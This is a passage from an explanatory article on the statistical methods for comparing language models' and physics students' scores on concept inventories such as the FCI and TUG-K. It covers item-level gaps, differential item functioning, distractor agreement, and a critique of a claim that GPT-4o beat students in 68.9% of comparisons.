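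Grouping the items by topic hides some of the differences between ChatGPT's scores and the students'. ChatGPT was 34 points behind the students at finding a velocity from a position graph, but the gap was less than 20 points on every other topic. It did better than the students at finding an acceleration from a velocity graph and at choosing a graph to match a description. But its results varied so much between items on the same topic that Polverini and Gregorcic warn against drawing strong conclusions about topics. For example, items 5 and 6 test nearly the same skill with different graphs. Students found them about equally hard, but ChatGPT's scores on them were far apart.

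A model can also score well above students on average and still fail an item they find easy. GPT-5.2 without hidden reasoning never solved relativity item Q4, about the drone and the boat, but its average was 11.8 points above the students'. On the other 20 items, it led by nearly 17 points. A teacher who knew only the averages would have no reason to expect the failure on Q4.

Researchers can summarize such differences by averaging the absolute gap between model and student scores on each item. If the result is much larger than the gap between their average scores, the model and the students have different strengths and weaknesses that those averages don't show. With few runs, some of the item gaps will be due to chance, so researchers should report this figure with an estimate of run-to-run error.

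### Why 60 runs are not 60 students

The students' scores vary mostly because some students know more physics than others and do better on most items. The 60 ChatGPT tests all came from the same model and differ only through the random choice of words, so their narrow spread doesn't mean that ChatGPT was more consistent than an individual student would be.

On the relativity inventory, the students' standard deviation of 4.0 points corresponds to a variance of 16. If their answers to different items were unrelated, the variance could be at most 21 × ¼, or 5.25. By this rough calculation, at least two-thirds of the variance exists because students who get one item right tend to get others right too. GPT-5.2's runs have no such pattern, and its item scores imply a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points between complete tests.

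Running a model more times gives a more precise estimate of that model's score, just as a researcher who kept retesting one student would learn more about that student but nothing about the class. A significance test that treats the 60 runs as people can therefore show only whether this model's average on these items differs from the average of students like these.

The model's average is more informative when placed among the students' individual scores. ChatGPT averaged 10.85 points on the TUG-K, so at least half of the students did better. On the relativity inventory, GPT-5.2 without hidden reasoning scored about 0.6 standard deviations above the student average. If the students' scores followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the students would have scored higher than the model.

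Researchers have also tried to make one model answer like a class. Kieser, Wulff and colleagues (2023), in *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT*, gave GPT-4 the FCI with its figures described in words. When they told it to answer as a member of one student cohort or another, its answers did not vary. When they told it to answer as someone with a particular misconception, its answers varied a great deal and resembled real students' answers in some respects. But the researchers had put that variety into the prompts, so the result doesn't make 60 ordinary runs any more like 60 students.

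### Wrong answers in common

A model that makes the same mistakes as students should choose the same wrong options. Tufino and colleagues list the most popular wrong option on each item for every model and for the students. For the 11 items that GPT-5.2 got wrong at least once with hidden reasoning off, the table shows the share of all responses that went to the most popular wrong option.

| Item | GPT-5.2's most common wrong answer | Students' most common wrong answer |
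|---|---|---|
| Q1 | B (20%) | B (13%) |
| Q2 | D (23%) | A (15%) |
| Q4 | C (100%) | B (9%) |
| Q6 | B (13%) | B (43%) |
| Q10 | A (17%) | A (12%) |
| Q13 | B (3%) | B (24%) |
| Q15 | E (93%) | A (30%) |
| Q16 | A (70%) | C (24%) |
| Q17 | B (40%) | A (27%) |
| Q20 | B (47%) | A (42%) |
| Q21 | D (57%) | A (10%) |

GPT-5.2's favourite distractor matches the students' on four of the 11 items, all of which the model got right in at least three-quarters of its runs. It matches on none of the five items that the model usually got wrong. If each item has three or four distractors, random picks would match the students' favourite on about three or four items, so the overall agreement is no better than chance.

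The mismatch fits what the models wrote. When GPT-5.2 got Q4 wrong, it had misread the drawing, whereas students' wrong answers are more likely to come from mistaken ideas about motion. But Tufino and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about how the models work from agreement on single items. Translation may also have slightly changed some distractors, which could make them more or less tempting.

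They also measured how widely the answers were spread, using Shannon entropy. If *p* is the share of responses that went to an option, the entropy of an item is

*H* = − sum over the options of *p* × log₂ *p*

The entropy is 0 if every response is the same and 2 if four options are equally popular. Across the 21 items, all three models' answers were significantly more concentrated than the students' (p < 0.005 for each).

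The lower entropy of the models' answers is weaker evidence of a difference in kind between models and students than it appears. The models were right more often, which concentrated their answers on the correct option and lowered the entropy. Calculating entropy from the wrong answers alone would remove this effect, but a difference would probably remain, because one model answering 30 times is bound to vary less than 267 people answering once each. The natural comparison is with a single student taking the test repeatedly, who would probably repeat many answers too.

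### Harder at the same total score

A large gap between two groups on one item can mean that one group is better at the whole test, or that something about the item puts the other group at a disadvantage. Test developers separate these explanations by comparing people with the same total score. If the item is still harder for one group, it shows differential item functioning (DIF). Developers usually look for DIF between groups of people, such as those who took a test in different languages.

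A common method is logistic regression. Let *P* be the chance of a correct answer to the item and *S* the total score on the test. Let *G* be 1 for the model and 0 for a student. The equation is

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*S* + *b*₂*G* + *b*₃*SG*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The coefficient *b*₁ measures how much more likely high scorers are to get the item right. If *b*₃ is zero, *b*₂ is the gap between the groups at any given total score, and a negative *b*₂ means the item is harder for the model. If *b*₃ isn't zero, the gap depends on the total score.

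Item 17 of the TUG-K shows how large such a gap can be. The students' odds of a correct answer were 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, and ChatGPT's were 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, so the students' odds were about 44 times as high. In educational testing, a common rule of thumb counts a ratio of about 1.9 as large. The ratio of 44 compares ChatGPT with all the students, not only those with similar total scores. But even if only half of the students with ChatGPT's total score had answered correctly, their odds would have been 19 times ChatGPT's.

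None of the physics studies discussed here reports a DIF analysis of models and students, and the standard method needs some care with models:

- A model's total score hardly varies between runs, so the data contain almost no information about *b*₃.
- The regression treats 60 runs as 60 people, which makes *b*₂ look more certain than it is.
- If the model never gets an item right, as with GPT-5.2 on Q4, the ordinary estimate of *b*₂ runs off to minus infinity. A penalized version of the regression avoids this.
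- A model that scores close to 100% has few students to match it with.
- The method assumes that the total measures the same ability in both groups. If many items work differently for the model, that assumption fails.

Because the model's total score has so few usable differences, a simpler comparison works nearly as well. On the TUG-K, researchers could select the students who scored 10 to 12 points, the range of the middle half of ChatGPT's scores, and compare their results with ChatGPT's on each item. They would need each student's answers, since a published average isn't enough.

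DIF shows that an item works differently for the model, but not why. The cause could be a drawing, a translated word, an item the model saw in training, or the reasoning the model wrote before answering. To test whether the reasoning is responsible, researchers can repeat the analysis for the letter-only condition. If the item favours the model only when it reasons in writing, the reasoning probably explains the advantage. If the gap is the same in both conditions, another cause is more likely.

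### The claim that GPT-4o won 68.9% of comparisons

In the broadest comparison of a model with physics students, Kortemeyer and colleagues report that GPT-4o outperformed the average undergraduate in 68.9% of cases. They did not calculate this percentage by counting how many classes the model outscored.

They searched the literature for students' post-course scores on each inventory and averaged the scores they found. They then compared that average with GPT-4o's score on every language version of the inventory and counted how often GPT-4o scored higher. The FCI therefore counts 32 times, because it exists in 32 of the languages they tested, while an inventory available only in English counts once.

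All 32 FCI comparisons use the same student figure. GPT-4o scored 20% on the Punjabi version and 22% on the Tamil one, which suggests that it could barely read them. Both count as comparisons in which students outscored GPT-4o, but the paper has no separate scores for students who took the test in Punjabi or Tamil. Differences like these reflect GPT-4o's command of the language more than how its physics compares with that of students.

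The student figures are also uncertain. Kortemeyer and colleagues say they collected them on a "best-effort" basis and that they may not be representative. For the FCI they list two published averages, 56% and 66%, so the gap between a model's score and the student average shifts by 10 percentage points depending on which one is used.

| Student average on the FCI | Language versions on which GPT-4o scored higher (of 32) |
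|---|---|
| 56% (lower published figure) | 24 |
| 61% (mean of the two) | 19 |
| 66% (higher published figure) | 12 |

On other inventories, too, the comparison depends on which students are used. Published class averages on the Mechanics Baseline Test range from 35% to 73%. For the TUG-K, Kortemeyer and colleagues list a student average of 59%, while the students in the 2023 ChatGPT study averaged 47%. GPT-4o scored 55% on the English version, below the first group and above the second.

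Counting wins also ignores their size. GPT-4o beat 61% on 19 FCI versions, but by 3 points or less on four of them. It can win even with a low score, as on the English version of a geometrical optics test, where it got only 27% but the students had averaged 18%.

Since the prompt always asked for reasoning before the answer, nobody can tell how many of the wins depended on it. Narrow wins are the most likely to disappear in a letter-only condition. But written reasoning can also lower a score, especially on items with pictures, so some of the losses might turn into wins. (Non-answers, which counted as wrong, were too rare to change much.)

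Kortemeyer and colleagues fairly describe the comparison as a rough indicator. Test developers aim for student averages near 50%, so beating the average broadly means scoring above 50%. In almost every case, some students still did better than GPT-4o, as did the graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for whom scores were available. The data support the claim that GPT-4o, when told to reason first, often scored above published undergraduate averages, but they don't justify treating 68.9% as the chance that it would beat a given class.

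A better summary would use one comparison per inventory, in the language the students used, and report the size of each difference and the range of published student averages. A group with access to GPT-4o could add runs in which the model answers with only a letter, and see how many of the differences change sign.

### Sentences that the evidence permits

The table gives examples of how to word a result. The examples without numbers are templates for studies that nobody has yet run on these tests.

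| Evidence | Sentence it permits |
|---|---|
| A model's score with one prompt and averages from the literature | "With a prompt that asked for reasoning first, GPT-4o scored 69% on the English FCI. Published averages for students after a course include 56% and 66%." |
| A model and one group of students on the same items | "GPT-5.2 averaged 73.3% on the relativity inventory with a written derivation and no hidden reasoning, 11.8 points above 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento." |
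| Runs in a chat application with no instructions | "In October 2023, uploading a screenshot of a TUG-K item to ChatGPT-4 produced the right option about 42% of the time." |
| A letter-only condition and a written-reasoning condition | "The model scored above the student average when it could write out its reasoning, but not when it had to give only a letter." |
| Results for each item | "GPT-5.2 got Q4 wrong in every run without hidden reasoning, although about 84% of students got it right." |
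| The wrong options that each side chose | "On the five items that GPT-5.2 usually got wrong without hidden reasoning, its most common wrong answer was never the students' most common one." |
| Answers from students with the same total score as the model | "This item was harder for the model than for students who did equally well on the whole test." |
| Students randomly assigned to explain or only to choose | "Asking for an explanation first raised the model's score by more than it raised the students'." |
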